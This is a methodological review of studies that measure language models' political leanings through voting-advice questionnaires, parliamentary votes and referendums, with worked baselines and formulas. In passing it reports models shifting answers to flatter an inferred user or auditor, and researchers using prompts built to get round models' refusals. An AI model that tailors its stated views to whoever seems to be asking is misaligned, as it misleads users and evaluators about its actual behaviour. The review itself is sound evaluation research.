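Here N is the number of statements, a_s is the party's answer to statement s, b_s is the model's answer, and R is the range of the answer scale, which is 2 if disagree is coded as 0, neutral as 1 and agree as 2. A statement adds one point if the answers are identical, half a point if only one of them is neutral, and nothing if they are opposite. Exler and colleagues worked out this rule from the script of the Wahl-O-Mat's web page, and Batzner and colleagues use the same scoring.

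Here is an invented example with five statements and three parties:

| Statement | Left | Centre | Right | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the top rate of income tax | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Set a speed limit on all motorways | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Subsidise renewable energy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cap rents | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Return to nuclear power | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of differences from the model | 1 | 5 | 9 | |
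| Agreement with the model | 90% | 50% | 10% | |

The largest possible sum is 10, five statements times a range of 2, so the Left party's agreement is 1 − 1/10, or 90%.

### Why a score needs a baseline

A score of 90% looks like strong evidence that the model shares the Left party's views. But a program that output "agree" every time, whatever the statement, would score 80%, because the Left party supports four of the five proposals. Three simple baselines show how much agreement a respondent can get without taking in the statements:

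| Respondent | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Always agrees | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Always neutral | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Model's own answers in random order | 62% | 58% | 38% |

The last row keeps the model's three agreements, one neutral answer and one disagreement, but assigns them to the statements at random and averages over every possible order. It shows what the model would score from its general tendency to agree alone. The model is 28 points above this baseline for the Left party and 28 below it for the Right party, so its answers depend on the content of the statements. The always-neutral row shows that a model that avoids taking sides will look close to any party that often does the same.

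Real questionnaires have this imbalance too. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) simulated a respondent who always agreed with statements from seven European countries, and found that it matched left and centre parties more often than right-wing ones. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) reports that the German Greens agreed with 52% of 722 Wahl-O-Mat statements from 2021 to 2025, and the AfD with 45%. In a separate set of 30 statements, only slightly fewer than one election's Wahl-O-Mat contains, the Greens agreed with 73% and the AfD with 30%. If only identical answers count, a respondent who always agrees would look 7 points closer to the Greens than to the AfD on the long list and 43 points closer on the short one.

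Acquiescence bias is survey researchers' term for the tendency to agree with any assertion, whatever its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence of it among people answering political questions. In tests of logical inference on language models, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". It is therefore safer to build a baseline from each model's own mix of answers than to assume that models tend to agree.

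A baseline can also strengthen a result. On the Political Compass Test, agreement counts as right-wing more often than left-wing, according to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026). A respondent who mildly agrees with the statements would therefore score slightly to the right, but models scored strongly to the left.

### German state and federal elections

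GermanPartiesQA combines the Wahl-O-Mat statements for ten state elections and one federal election between 2021 and 2023, 418 in all. Batzner and colleagues put them to six models in May 2024. These are the scores for the newer model from each of the three developers:

| | Greens | SPD | Left | CDU/CSU | FDP | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 70.4% | 67.3% | 50.3% | 50.7% | 36.7% |
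| Command R+ | 65.9% | 68.1% | 59.2% | 56.6% | 56.4% | 41.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 64.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 54.1% | 52.8% | 41.8% |

The SPD is the centre-left Social Democratic party, the CDU/CSU is the centre-right alliance, and the FDP is economically liberal. All six models agreed most with the Greens or the SPD and least with the AfD. A respondent who always chose neutral would score 50% with any party that never did, so the CDU/CSU and FDP scores are close to what a model could get without taking any positions. GPT-4o's scores are more spread out than Claude 3 Sonnet's. This could reflect a political difference, but counting refusals as neutral also pulls scores towards 50%.

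The scores vary little between runs, but they could still change with a different set of statements. If the statements were a random sample of political issues, a score of 70% would have a standard error of about 7 points with 38 statements and 2 points with 418. Combining elections therefore makes the scores much more precise, though it mixes the issues of different states and years.

Adding a sentence about the user to the prompt can change a model's scores by several points. When Batzner and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the user was Friedrich Merz, then the CDU/CSU's parliamentary leader, its agreement with his party rose by 8.7 points. When they said the user was the AfD's Alice Weidel, the answers still matched the CDU/CSU and FDP (both about 63%) better than the AfD (55%). Telling the model to play the politician had much the same effect. In the version published in 2025, they therefore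 describe the change as the model following a role, and doubt that it shows flattery of the user.

### Model size and language

Exler and colleagues put the 38 statements for the 2025 federal election to seven models with downloadable weights, in German and English. To calculate a left-right score, they treated each model's agreement with the five main parliamentary parties as electoral support and allocated seats accordingly. They assigned each party a position based on the seating in parliament: −1 for the Left, −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the CDU/CSU and 1 for the AfD. The model's score is the average of these positions, weighted by each party's seats.

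Larger models scored further left. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) averaged 9% left of centre, those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and larger ones averaged 22%. The percentages look small because even a party the model often disagrees with gets some seats. A model that agreed 80% with the Left, 75% with both the SPD and the Greens, 50% with the CDU/CSU and 35% with the AfD would score only 18%.

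The comparison involves few models, and those with 32 billion parameters come from different developers than the smallest and largest ones. The best evidence that size affects the score is that large Llama models scored further left than small ones from the same series. The axis is also a problem because it puts the Greens in the centre, so a model that matched the Greens perfectly and agreed with no other party would score 0.

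On average, the models scored 13.5% to the left in German and 15.0% in English. Individual models' scores changed by an average of 3.5 points between the two languages, so a difference of 1.5 points across seven models is weak evidence of a general pattern, though Exler and colleagues think political preferences probably do vary with language. A model's score can also change because it gives more neutral answers. These pull every party's score towards 50%, which brings the left-right score closer to zero even if the model's other answers stay the same. Simplescaling S1 gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English.

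Kurtulus and Kruspe used the same 38 statements with GPT-3.5, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek's chat model. They counted only identical answers as agreement, so a neutral answer earned nothing against a party that took a side. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Prompt language | Greens | SPD | Left | CDU/CSU | FDP | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58% | 55% | 58% | 26% | 34% | 11% |
| German | 84% | 76% | 66% | 45% | 45% | 26% |

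GPT-3.5 agreed more with every party in German, probably because it gave more definite answers in that language. A shift to the left should have lowered its agreement with the AfD. Kurtulus and Kruspe report that *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, a study of the 2024 European election, also got clearer positions in German than in English. Simplescaling S1 did the opposite, so the effect of language seems to depend on the model.

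With 38 statements, each answer that matches a party's adds 2.6 points to that party's score. The Greens' eight-point lead over the SPD when GPT-3.5 answers in German therefore comes from three statements.

Different methods can give quite different scores for the same model. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025), GPT-4o agreed 86% with the SPD and 25% with the AfD, a gap of 61 points. In the earlier GermanPartiesQA, the gap was 34 points. *A Cautionary Tale* used statements for a different election, a prompt designed to get round refusals, and weights that GPT-4o chose for each statement. The larger gap is therefore not evidence that GPT-4o had moved to the left.

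### Newer tests in 2026

Newer models have produced similar results in Denmark. In February and March 2026, researchers led by Stephanie Brandl tested several models, including ones from OpenAI and Google, on statements from the Danish candidate tests of 2022 and 2026. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all of them were at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative.

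However, new chatbots may not all lean left. In the 2025 German study, Grok 3 mini agreed most with the Greens, at 66% in English. In *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, Fratzscher (2026) told five chatbots to act as economists and predict the effects of four possible German governments. SuperGrok 4.1 rated an AfD government most effective on nearly half of the indicators, while the other four chatbots almost never did. Because these were forecasts rather than answers to policy statements, they don't show how SuperGrok would score on the Wahl-O-Mat, but they are a good reason to test new versions of Grok instead of relying on the Grok 3 mini result.

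### The same statements in 27 countries

National questionnaires differ from country to country, so a 70% match with a German party isn't comparable to a 70% match with a Danish one. EU&I, a European application whose earlier editions Da Silva and colleagues studied, uses the same statements in every country. For the 2024 European Parliament election, its 152 experts placed 284 parties across all 27 member states, according to the European University Institute's *Research helping citizens and citizens helping research* (2025). Users saw 30 statements, including one proposing higher taxes on the wealthiest people.

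Because the statements are shared across countries, a researcher can collect one set of answers from a model and compare it with parties in every member state. The researcher can then find the closest party in each country and see whether the same answers are left of most parties in one country but in the middle in another. On the five-point scale, R in the formula is 4. The experts also had to support each party's position with a passage from a document or the media, so the researcher can check surprising results against these passages.

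Statements shared across countries leave out many national disputes, and they distinguish between parties better in some countries than in others. If all of a country's parties give the same answers to 10 of the 30 statements, only the other 20 can show which party is closest to the model.

As with tax-funded health care, the same answer can mean different things in countries with different current policies. A party in a high-tax country may oppose raising taxes on the wealthy and still want them to pay more than a left-wing party elsewhere proposes.

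Some studies use these questionnaires to test how well models predict parties' answers, rather than to measure the models' own positions. In *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation*, Chalkidis (2024) had Mixtral predict how parties answered the EU&I statements. Its accuracy averaged 82% but ranged from 50% to 95% across political groups. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes a similar test with 4,788 Wahl-O-Mat answers from 64 parties and deliberately does not test models' own positions. Accuracy on these tests does not show how closely a model's own answers would match a party's.

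### Consistency under rewording

An agreement score means little if the model's answers change with the wording of the statements. Ceron and colleagues tested for this with 239 statements from questionnaires in Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland. For each statement, they wrote three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite. For "The government should raise taxes", the negation is "The government should not raise taxes" and the opposite is "The government should lower taxes". A consistent model should give the same answer to the original and its paraphrases, and the reverse answer to the negation and the opposite.

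They also used six instructions, swapped the order of the answer options, and collected 30 answers to each prompt. An answer counted as stable only if the model clearly favoured one side, which in practice required about 22 of the 30 answers to match.

The models, which date from 2023 or earlier, did much better on paraphrases than on negation. Ceron and colleagues measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two sets of answers always match, 0 if they match only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they tend to be opposites. On paraphrases, Llama 2 70B scored 0.89, almost the same as six student volunteers (0.90). On negated statements, where a lower score is better, it scored −0.36 and the students −0.69. The students' score on negation suggests that this test is hard. Replacing a statement with its opposite is also an imperfect test, since somebody who wants to leave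 taxes unchanged should disagree with both raising and lowering them.

Smaller models were also sensitive to the instructions. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer under all six instructions for 83% of the statements, but Llama 2 7B did so for only 36%.

Ceron and colleagues then looked only at statements that passed every test. They analysed agreements and disagreements separately to check that a tendency to agree wasn't driving the result, and the models were closest to left-wing parties in both groups. But their positions were not consistently left-wing across policy areas. The medium-sized and large models generally supported environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society, but most also favoured law and order, and they had no clear position on migration.

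Removing unstable answers makes the remaining ones more trustworthy, but it can also change the questionnaire's balance of topics. One model had too few stable answers on migration or on law and order to show a position on either. If statements on those topics are removed, an overall agreement score mostly reflects the model's answers on other issues. Researchers should therefore report which statements failed the stability checks. Later work also uses these checks. For example, *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) applied them to 15 models in five languages.

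### Choosing and weighting the statements

Designers of voting advice questionnaires look for statements on which parties disagree, as the European University Institute explains for EU&I. This helps voters tell the parties apart, but it leaves out policies that all of them support. A model that agrees 40% with the CDU/CSU on such a questionnaire therefore doesn't necessarily oppose 60% of the party's policies. The number of statements on a topic may also be out of proportion to its importance. Six statements about climate policy would make up 16% of a 38-statement questionnaire, whether or not climate was a major issue in the election.

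The basic formula gives every statement the same weight, although some matter far more to voters and parties than others. The Wahl-O-Mat lets users count chosen statements twice. With a weight w_s for each statement, the formula becomes:

A = 1 − Σ (w_s × |a_s − b_s|) / (R × Σ w_s)

In the invented example, the model's agreement with the Centre party was 50%. Doubling the weight of the speed limit lowers it to 42%, and doubling the weight of renewable energy raises it to 58%. A voter can give more weight to the issues she cares about, but it is less clear whose priorities should apply to a model. The researcher could use expert ratings of how important each issue is to a party, or survey data on voters' priorities. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) used a comparison weighted by importance to judge a chatbot's advice to voters.

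The number of parties on each side can also distort a summary. Suppose a model agrees 80% with the only left-wing party and 40% with the only right-wing one. If the researcher allocates seats in proportion to these scores, the left gets 67% of them. If the left-wing party splits into three parties with identical answers, the left gets 86%, although the model's answers haven't changed. Counting how many left-wing parties are among a model's closest matches has the same problem. Exler and colleagues limited it by leaving small parties, such as the Pirates and the pro-European Volt, out of their left-right score. Reporting each party's score separately avoids it.

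### Forced answers and ordinary use

Like the compass test, voting advice questionnaires differ from ordinary chatbot use. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) points out that their fixed options make models easy to compare but can affect the results, so it also collected free-text answers. Batzner and colleagues kept the neutral option partly because earlier research had found that forcing models to agree or disagree tended to make them look more left-wing.

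In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) put the 22 statements of the 2019 EU&I questionnaire to Llama 2 13B, an older model. By default, it refused to give an opinion on any of them, and they could force answers only with prompts designed to get round the refusals. After they trained versions of the model on speeches from the European Parliament, the option a model chose often contradicted the explanation it generated. A score based on the chosen options alone would have missed these contradictions, so they had to read the explanations and code the positions by hand.

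Even a free-text question can affect the answer by suggesting who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* argues that no wording is completely neutral, because any question may contain such clues. Its evidence comes from American politics, but GPT-3.5's answers to the prompts written as Merz and Weidel shifted in a similar way. A researcher could repeat the questionnaire with several descriptions of the user and report the range of scores for each party.

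## Placing a model with parliamentary votes

Chen and colleagues used parliamentary votes rather than a questionnaire to place models alongside parties on the economic and GAL-TAN scales of the Chapel Hill survey. Their PoliBias benchmarks cover three countries.

| Country | Proposals | Period | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,701 | 2022–2024 | 15 |
| Norway | 10,584 | 2018–2024 | 9 |
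| Spain | 2,480 | 2016–2025 | 10 |

Eight models voted on proposals from all three countries: Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B, DeepSeek 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. NorskGPT voted only on the Norwegian proposals and Aguila 7B only on the Spanish ones. Most of these models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the two from OpenAI date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not describe current systems, although the method would work with newer ones.

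### What the models voted on

The models saw only a motion's operative clauses, which call for action, without the persuasive preamble. But a preamble can also contain information that a legislator would need. Suppose a clause calls on the government to "carry out the committee's third recommendation". Without the preamble, a model can't tell what the recommendation is, yet it must still output "for" or "against".

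Chen and colleagues coded a vote for a motion as 1, a vote against as −1 and, in Spain, an abstention as 0. The Spanish records list more than 270,000 votes by individual deputies, so the researchers used each party's majority vote. Nearly all the models' outputs were valid, but Mistral 7B gave unusable answers to 15% of the Dutch motions, or about 400.

### From votes to coordinates

Experts have rated the parties but not the models, so the researchers needed a rule for turning votes into coordinates. They estimated it from the parties, using partial least squares regression. Principal component analysis ignores the experts' scores, so its main component might reflect government and opposition instead of ideology. Partial least squares looks for the weighted sum of votes that varies most closely with those scores. For a single scale, the calculation starts like this:

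w_j = Σ_i (x_ij − x̄_j) × (y_i − ȳ)

t_i = Σ_j w_j × (x_ij − x̄_j)

ŷ_i = ȳ + c × t_i

Here x_ij is party i's vote on motion j, y_i is the party's expert score, and a bar marks an average across the parties. The weight w_j is positive if parties with high scores tended to support the motion, negative if they tended to oppose it, and zero if every party voted the same way. The sum of party i's weighted votes is t_i. An ordinary regression of the expert scores on t_i gives the slope c and the predicted score ŷ_i. The researcher can add further components by repeating the procedure on what the first left unexplained.

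In this invented parliament, four parties vote on four motions:

| | Expert GAL-TAN score | Motion 1 | Motion 2 | Motion 3 | Motion 4 | t | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −7 | 2.5 |
| Party B | 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −5 | 3.2 |
| Party C | 6 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Party D | 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Weight | | −2 | −2 | −1 | 2 | | |

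The average expert score is 5, so the parties' scores differ from it by −3, −1, 1 and 3. The weight of motion 1 is −3 − 1 − 1 − 3 = −8. Dividing all four weights by 4 makes the numbers smaller without changing the predictions. Party A's votes then give t = −2 − 2 − 1 − 2 = −7. The slope is 0.35, so Party A's predicted score is 5 − 0.35 × 7, or about 2.5.

To place a model, the researcher keeps the weights and slope fixed and enters the model's votes. A model that supports motions 1 and 3 and opposes the other two has t = −2 + 2 − 1 − 2 = −3 and a predicted score of 3.9, close to party B's expert score.

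To test the real maps, Chen and colleagues left out one party at a time, fitted the map to the others, and predicted the missing party's scores from its votes. These predictions explained 81% to 97% of the variance in the expert scores. This test is essential because a map with thousands of weights can reproduce the scores of 15 parties almost perfectly even if their votes are random.

The test is good evidence that votes reveal a party's position, but the party left out often has close allies among those that remain, while a model's votes may not resemble any party's. Ridge regression, another way of predicting scores from many votes, gave similar placements for the models. But both methods estimate their weights from the same few parties, so they could make the same errors when placing a model that votes differently from those parties.

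### Where the models landed

On the Dutch map, the models scored about 4 to 6 on economics and 5 to 6 on GAL-TAN. The progressive parties GroenLinks-PvdA, D66, Volt and the Party for the Animals (PvdD) scored about 1 to 2 on GAL-TAN. The models were therefore roughly 3 to 5 points closer to the traditional end than these parties, and nearer to DENK, ChristenUnie and the Christian Democratic CDA on that scale.

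In Norway the models were further left and closer to the GAL end, near the Labour Party, the Socialist Left, the Greens and the far-left Red Party. In Spain they formed a diagonal line between the moderate left and the centre. They were closest to the Socialists and two Catalan nationalist parties, ERC and Junts, and much further from the conservative Partido Popular and the far-right Vox.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models generally have centre-left economic positions and "liberal-progressive" social values. The description of social values fits the Norwegian map but not the Dutch one, where the models are near the middle of the GAL-TAN scale.

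The models appear more left-wing in the agreement scores. In the Netherlands, they agreed most with the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals, GroenLinks-PvdA and DENK, and least with two far-right parties, PVV and Forum for Democracy. In Norway, they agreed most with the Red Party, the Socialist Left and the Greens, and in Spain with the left-wing parties.

Both Dutch results could be correct. Suppose a model in the invented parliament votes like party A on half the motions and at random on the rest. On average it agrees with A on 75% of motions, B on 62.5%, C on 37.5% and D on 25%. But its expected GAL-TAN score is 3.8, which makes it look closest to party B. Random votes pull the score towards the middle without changing which party the model agrees with most.

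### Voters who ignore the motions

How far random votes pull a score depends on where a completely random voter would land. Suppose a program outputs "for" with the same probability, f, on every motion, whatever the text. Its expected score is:

ŷ(f) = ȳ − Σ β_j × x̄_j + (2f − 1) × Σ β_j

Here β_j is the motion's total effect on the score, which in the example is c × w_j. For a coin-flipping voter, f is 0.5 and the last term is zero. If the parties split evenly on each motion, as they do in the example, x̄_j is zero and the coin-flipper's expected score is the parties' average. An always-"for" voter scores to one side of the coin-flipper if motions supported by parties on that side carry more of the weight.

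| Voter in the invented parliament | Expected GAL-TAN score |
|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 5.0 |
| Always votes "for" | 3.9 |
| Always votes "against" | 6.1 |
| Votes like party A half the time, otherwise flips a coin | 3.8 |

The always-"for" voter looks mildly progressive because three of the four motions had more support from the parties nearer the GAL end. It gets the same score as the model that supported motions 1 and 3 and opposed the other two.

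With four motions, the score of a model that voted by coin flip would have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With 675 copies of each motion, 2,700 in all, the standard deviation would fall to 0.05. Real motions are not copies, so the actual spread would be larger, but several models that voted at random could still form a tight cluster on the map. The clustering in PoliBias therefore does not by itself show that the models share political positions.

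A general tendency to vote "for" could also produce a diagonal line like the one in Spain. As f rises from 0 to 1, the expected scores on both scales change at a constant rate, so the voter's expected position moves along a straight line. The diagonal might also arise because Spanish parties' economic and cultural positions are closely related, or because the models all lean the same way but vote with different consistency.

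Chen and colleagues do not report how often each model voted "for", or what a coin-flipper or an always-"for" voter would score. Without these figures, the Dutch GAL-TAN scores are hard to interpret. Random votes can pull a progressive voter's score towards the coin-flipper's, but on average not past it. The models score 5 to 6. They could still have a progressive tendency if a coin-flipper would score 6, but if it would score 4, random votes cannot explain their scores.

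These baselines would take little extra work to calculate, since the researchers would only need to run artificial votes through the fitted maps. The Swiss study *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* does include a significance test for its projection of 66 models. The models' distance from the centre of parliament was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002).

PoliBias does contain some evidence about random voting. For each vote, the researchers calculated the model's certainty:

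P_norm = max(P₊, P₋) / (P₊ + P₋)

P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of "for" and "against", so certainty runs from 0.5, an even choice, to 1. The two GPT models' certainty was usually close to 1, so they were unlikely to be choosing at random. But a model that always outputs "for" can also have a certainty of 1. Llama 2 7B's certainty was much lower, especially on the Dutch and Spanish motions.

The researchers also varied the instructions in five ways, such as adding detail, reversing the order of the options, or replacing "for" and "against" with "support" and "oppose". Smaller models changed some of their votes and the GPT models rarely did, but the overall pattern barely changed. This is evidence that the wording of the instructions did not cause the result. But the researchers would need to reverse the motions themselves to detect a tendency to vote "for", much as Ceron and colleagues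 did with questionnaire statements.

A model can receive a distinctive political position even when its answers are unreliable. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with members of Congress, using 1,221 votes since 2007. Most models gave largely the same answers when the researchers shuffled the options. The exception was Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, which ranked among the most liberal on the main partisan dimension.

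The positions of the study's newer models, such as GPT 5.4, also depended on the test. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on congressional votes but among the most liberal on survey questions. A model with strong views can also be placed in the middle if those views offset one another. On the survey questions, Mistral Large was liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

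### Motions from the opposition

The position of a voter who always votes "for" depends on which parties support the most motions, which depends partly on who is in government. In *Reaching across the aisle*, Louwerse, Otjes and colleagues explain that the Dutch parliament votes on essentially every proposal a party submits, and that motions are not binding. Opposition parties can therefore use them to criticise the government or publicise their own policies. The number of motions reached a record in 2022, the first year of the Dutch data (Vorsteveld, 2023).

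When a governing party votes against a motion only to keep its coalition agreement, a model that supports the motion matches the opposition. This problem varies between parliaments. Hix and Noury (2016, *Government-opposition or left-right?*) analysed votes in 16 legislatures and found that being in government or opposition influenced votes more than policy positions did in most institutional settings. Left-right positions mattered more under minority governments, which have to find allies issue by issue. Spain had minority governments throughout the PoliBias period and Norway for most of it, so their votes may be a better guide to parties' policy positions.

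The divide between government and opposition parties is also weaker in the Netherlands than in some countries. Louwerse and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0, where the two sides vote no differently, to 1, where they are completely opposed. After allowing for whether the government had a majority and how divided it was on the issue, they found that Dutch votes scored 0.22 lower than Swedish ones. However, they studied only legislation and amendments, not the motions that PoliBias uses. Van Well, in *Why opposition parties sometimes help governments pass laws*, reports that opposition parties in the Netherlands and three other countries often support government bills.

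The PoliBias agreement scores are partly consistent with an opposition effect. The four Dutch parties and three Norwegian parties with which the models agreed most were all in opposition throughout the period. Agreement was lower with Norway's Labour Party, which entered government in 2021. But the Dutch far-right party Forum for Democracy was also in opposition throughout, and the models agreed with it far less. The effect therefore cannot fully explain the scores unless far-right parties supported many fewer motions than the left-wing opposition did.

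Researchers could test this by running the projection separately for the periods before and after a change of government. Norway had a right-wing government until October 2021 and a centre-left one afterwards. If the right-wing parties supported more motions once they were in opposition, a voter that always votes "for" would appear to move to the right, while a model that votes on policy should stay in roughly the same place, provided the topics are similar.

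The Dutch data include votes that the radical right PVV cast in both opposition and government, but the map links them all to a single expert score on each scale. *The Dutch parliamentary elections of November 2023* (van Holsteyn and Irwin, 2025) describes how the government fell in July 2023 and the PVV won the most seats that November. The party joined the new government in July 2024.

### The same motion from another party

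Chen and colleagues also tested whether a party's name changed the models' votes. They told each model that a motion came from a particular party, repeated this for every party in the parliament, and compared the votes with those on the unattributed motion. They call the result the Entity Bias Index:

EBI(x) = 100% × (1/n) × Σ_i (R(x, i) − R(−, i))

R(x, i) is the model's vote on motion i when the prompt names party x, and R(−, i) is its vote when the prompt names no party. For this test, "for" counts as 1 and "against" as 0. If a model supports 1,500 of 2,700 motions with no party named and 1,365 when the prompt attributes them to the PVV, the index is −5%. The index shows only the net change, so a model that switched 135 votes to "against" would get the same score as one that switched 300 to "against" and 165 to "for".

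The models' support usually fell when the prompt named a right-wing party. This happened with four Dutch parties (VVD, SGP, PVV and Forum for Democracy), Norway's Conservatives and Progress Party, and Spain's Partido Popular and Vox. The effect was clearest for Llama 3 8B and the GPT models, and it was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Increases in support were generally smaller and less consistent, though in the Netherlands they were somewhat larger for left and centre-left parties.

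This is better evidence of a political difference than the maps, because it does not depend on the experts' scores or on which party really proposed the motion. A voter that always chose "for" would score exactly zero for every party. A voter that decided by coin flip would usually score within about three points of zero on the Dutch motions, since its index would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

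For some models, naming almost any party changed their support for a motion. Mistral 7B became less supportive when a motion was attributed to nearly any Norwegian party, and DeepSeek 7B did the same with Spanish parties. Llama 2 7B became more supportive of motions attributed to parties across the spectrum. Comparing scores across parties is therefore more informative than a single score. If the index is −12% for Vox and −10% for the Socialists, most of the effect comes from naming any party.

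A model can have a negative index for a party without treating it unfairly, because the party's name can clarify a vague motion. A call to "review asylum procedures" probably has a different aim coming from Vox than from the Socialists. If the motion spells out the policy in detail, the name adds little, and a change in the vote is harder to justify. Reporting the index separately for vague and detailed motions would help distinguish the two cases.

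### Votes in the European Parliament

The European Parliament has no governing majority in the usual sense, and Hix and Noury found that its political groups lined up from left to right on the main dimension of voting. This makes its votes useful for placing models, but a model's tendency to vote "for" can still distort its placement.

In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had four models vote on 47 major proposals from 2024. They described each proposal with anonymised speeches by representatives of the political groups. When not told to imitate a politician, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 72B each supported 43 proposals, and Llama 3 8B supported 46. Their votes were closest to those of the centre-left S&D and the liberal Renew groups.

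The Llama 3 models' match with S&D and Renew may show little more than that these groups supported most of the proposals, though Kreutner and colleagues see it as consistent with a centre-left bias. A voter who always chose "for" would differ from Llama 3 70B on only four proposals, so the two voters' agreement with any group could differ by at most nine percentage points. For Llama 3 8B, the maximum difference is two points.

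About two-thirds of the speeches were in favour of the proposals, which could have encouraged the models to vote "for". To test this, the researchers had Llama 3 70B rewrite every speech to argue the opposite side. Llama 3 70B then supported 32 proposals instead of 43, and Llama 3 8B supported 38 instead of 46, so the speeches did influence the Llama models. The Qwen models' votes did not change. They may have had firm positions on the proposals, or they may have tended to vote "for" regardless of the arguments.

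In *Demographics and Democracy*, Yang, Han and Baldwin asked models to use the speeches of members of the European Parliament to predict how they had voted. The test had 774 votes for and 774 against, so that always answering "for" would give an accuracy of exactly 50%.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random votes | 50% |
| GPT-4o with the topic and the speaker's gender, but no speech | 50% |
| Usual vote of the speaker's political group | 65% |
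| GPT-4o with the speech | 84% |
| Majority vote of the speaker's group on the same proposal | 88% |

Without the speech, both GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 3B predicted "for" almost every time. PoliBias gives models operative clauses, which contain more information than a topic, but this result is still a good reason to report how often models vote "for" on those clauses.

In this test, a model predicts somebody else's vote, so its accuracy does not reveal its own position. Yang and colleagues interpret higher accuracy for left-leaning and centrist groups as a sign of political bias. When given the speech, Llama 3.2 was right about 89% of votes by S&D members but only 47% of those by members of the Left group. A simpler explanation could be that the model predicts "for" too often, which would make it most accurate for groups whose members usually voted "for", whatever their politics.

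## Whether questionnaire positions hold in referendums and written texts

If a questionnaire and a series of votes on real proposals both measure a model's political position, they should lead to similar conclusions about it. Researchers call this convergent validity. *Alignment Revisited* applies a related distinction from economics to language models. Stated preferences are those people report, and revealed preferences are those their choices show. The analogy is loose, because a model's vote in an experiment has no more consequences than its questionnaire answer.

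Politicians usually vote in line with their questionnaire answers. *Pre-Election Positions and Voting Behaviour in Parliament* (Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner, 2010) found that Swiss MPs' votes matched their earlier answers to the Smartvote questionnaire about 85% of the time. According to their working paper, *The Strength of Promissory Representation* (2009), the comparison used 34 questions that later came up in parliament, so the answers and votes concerned the same policies. MPs were most likely to vote against an earlier answer when it differed from their party group's position. Language models face no such pressure, but *Alignment Revisited* (2025) still expects their stated and revealed preferences to diverge because they learn from text written by inconsistent humans.

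### Swiss models on the questionnaire and at the ballot

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, the independent researcher Joel Barmettler compared models' Smartvote answers with their votes on Swiss referendums. The questionnaire part covers 66 models and 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. The prompts were in German and included arguments for and against each proposal.

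The models formed a tight cluster to the left of parliament's centre. On the main left-right axis, they varied less than the legislators within four of the six parties, and Chinese and Western models had much the same positions. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats (SP) and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP). On the map, however, the middle of the cluster was closest to the Green Liberals and the centrist party Die Mitte. In the Dutch parliamentary votes, the models likewise agreed more with left-wing parties but were closer to the centre on the map.

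For the referendum part, Barmettler gave nine flagship models the official information booklets for 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, and told them to answer yes or no. Each booklet came in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and in three lengths: a summary, the summary with factual background, and the full text with both sides' arguments. The main results use the German summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of these, which left eight models. Barmettler compared the models' answers with each party's official recommendation to voters.

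For each model, he ranked the six parties from left to right and calculated the correlation between their rank and their agreement with the model. A negative correlation means that parties further to the right agree less with the model.

| Eight flagship models | Smartvote | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Models with a significant correlation | 6 | 0 |
| Social Democrats' average lead over Die Mitte | 4 points | −22 points |

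Agreement usually peaked at Die Mitte or the economically liberal FDP and then fell for the SVP, so the positive correlation does not mean that the models agreed most with the far right. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, agreeing most with the Green Liberals on both instruments. The Smartvote gradient was also shallower than it appears from the correlation of −0.77, because a rank correlation reflects the order of the parties and not the size of the gaps between them.

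A model's position on Smartvote did not predict whether its referendum votes were closer to the Social Democrats or to the SVP (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55). However, eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction (95% confidence interval about −0.8 to 0.55).

### How much the reversal depends on the method

The test for the change in gradient gave p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with eight models, because all eight correlations moved in the same direction. If each were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of this would be 2 in 256, or 0.008.

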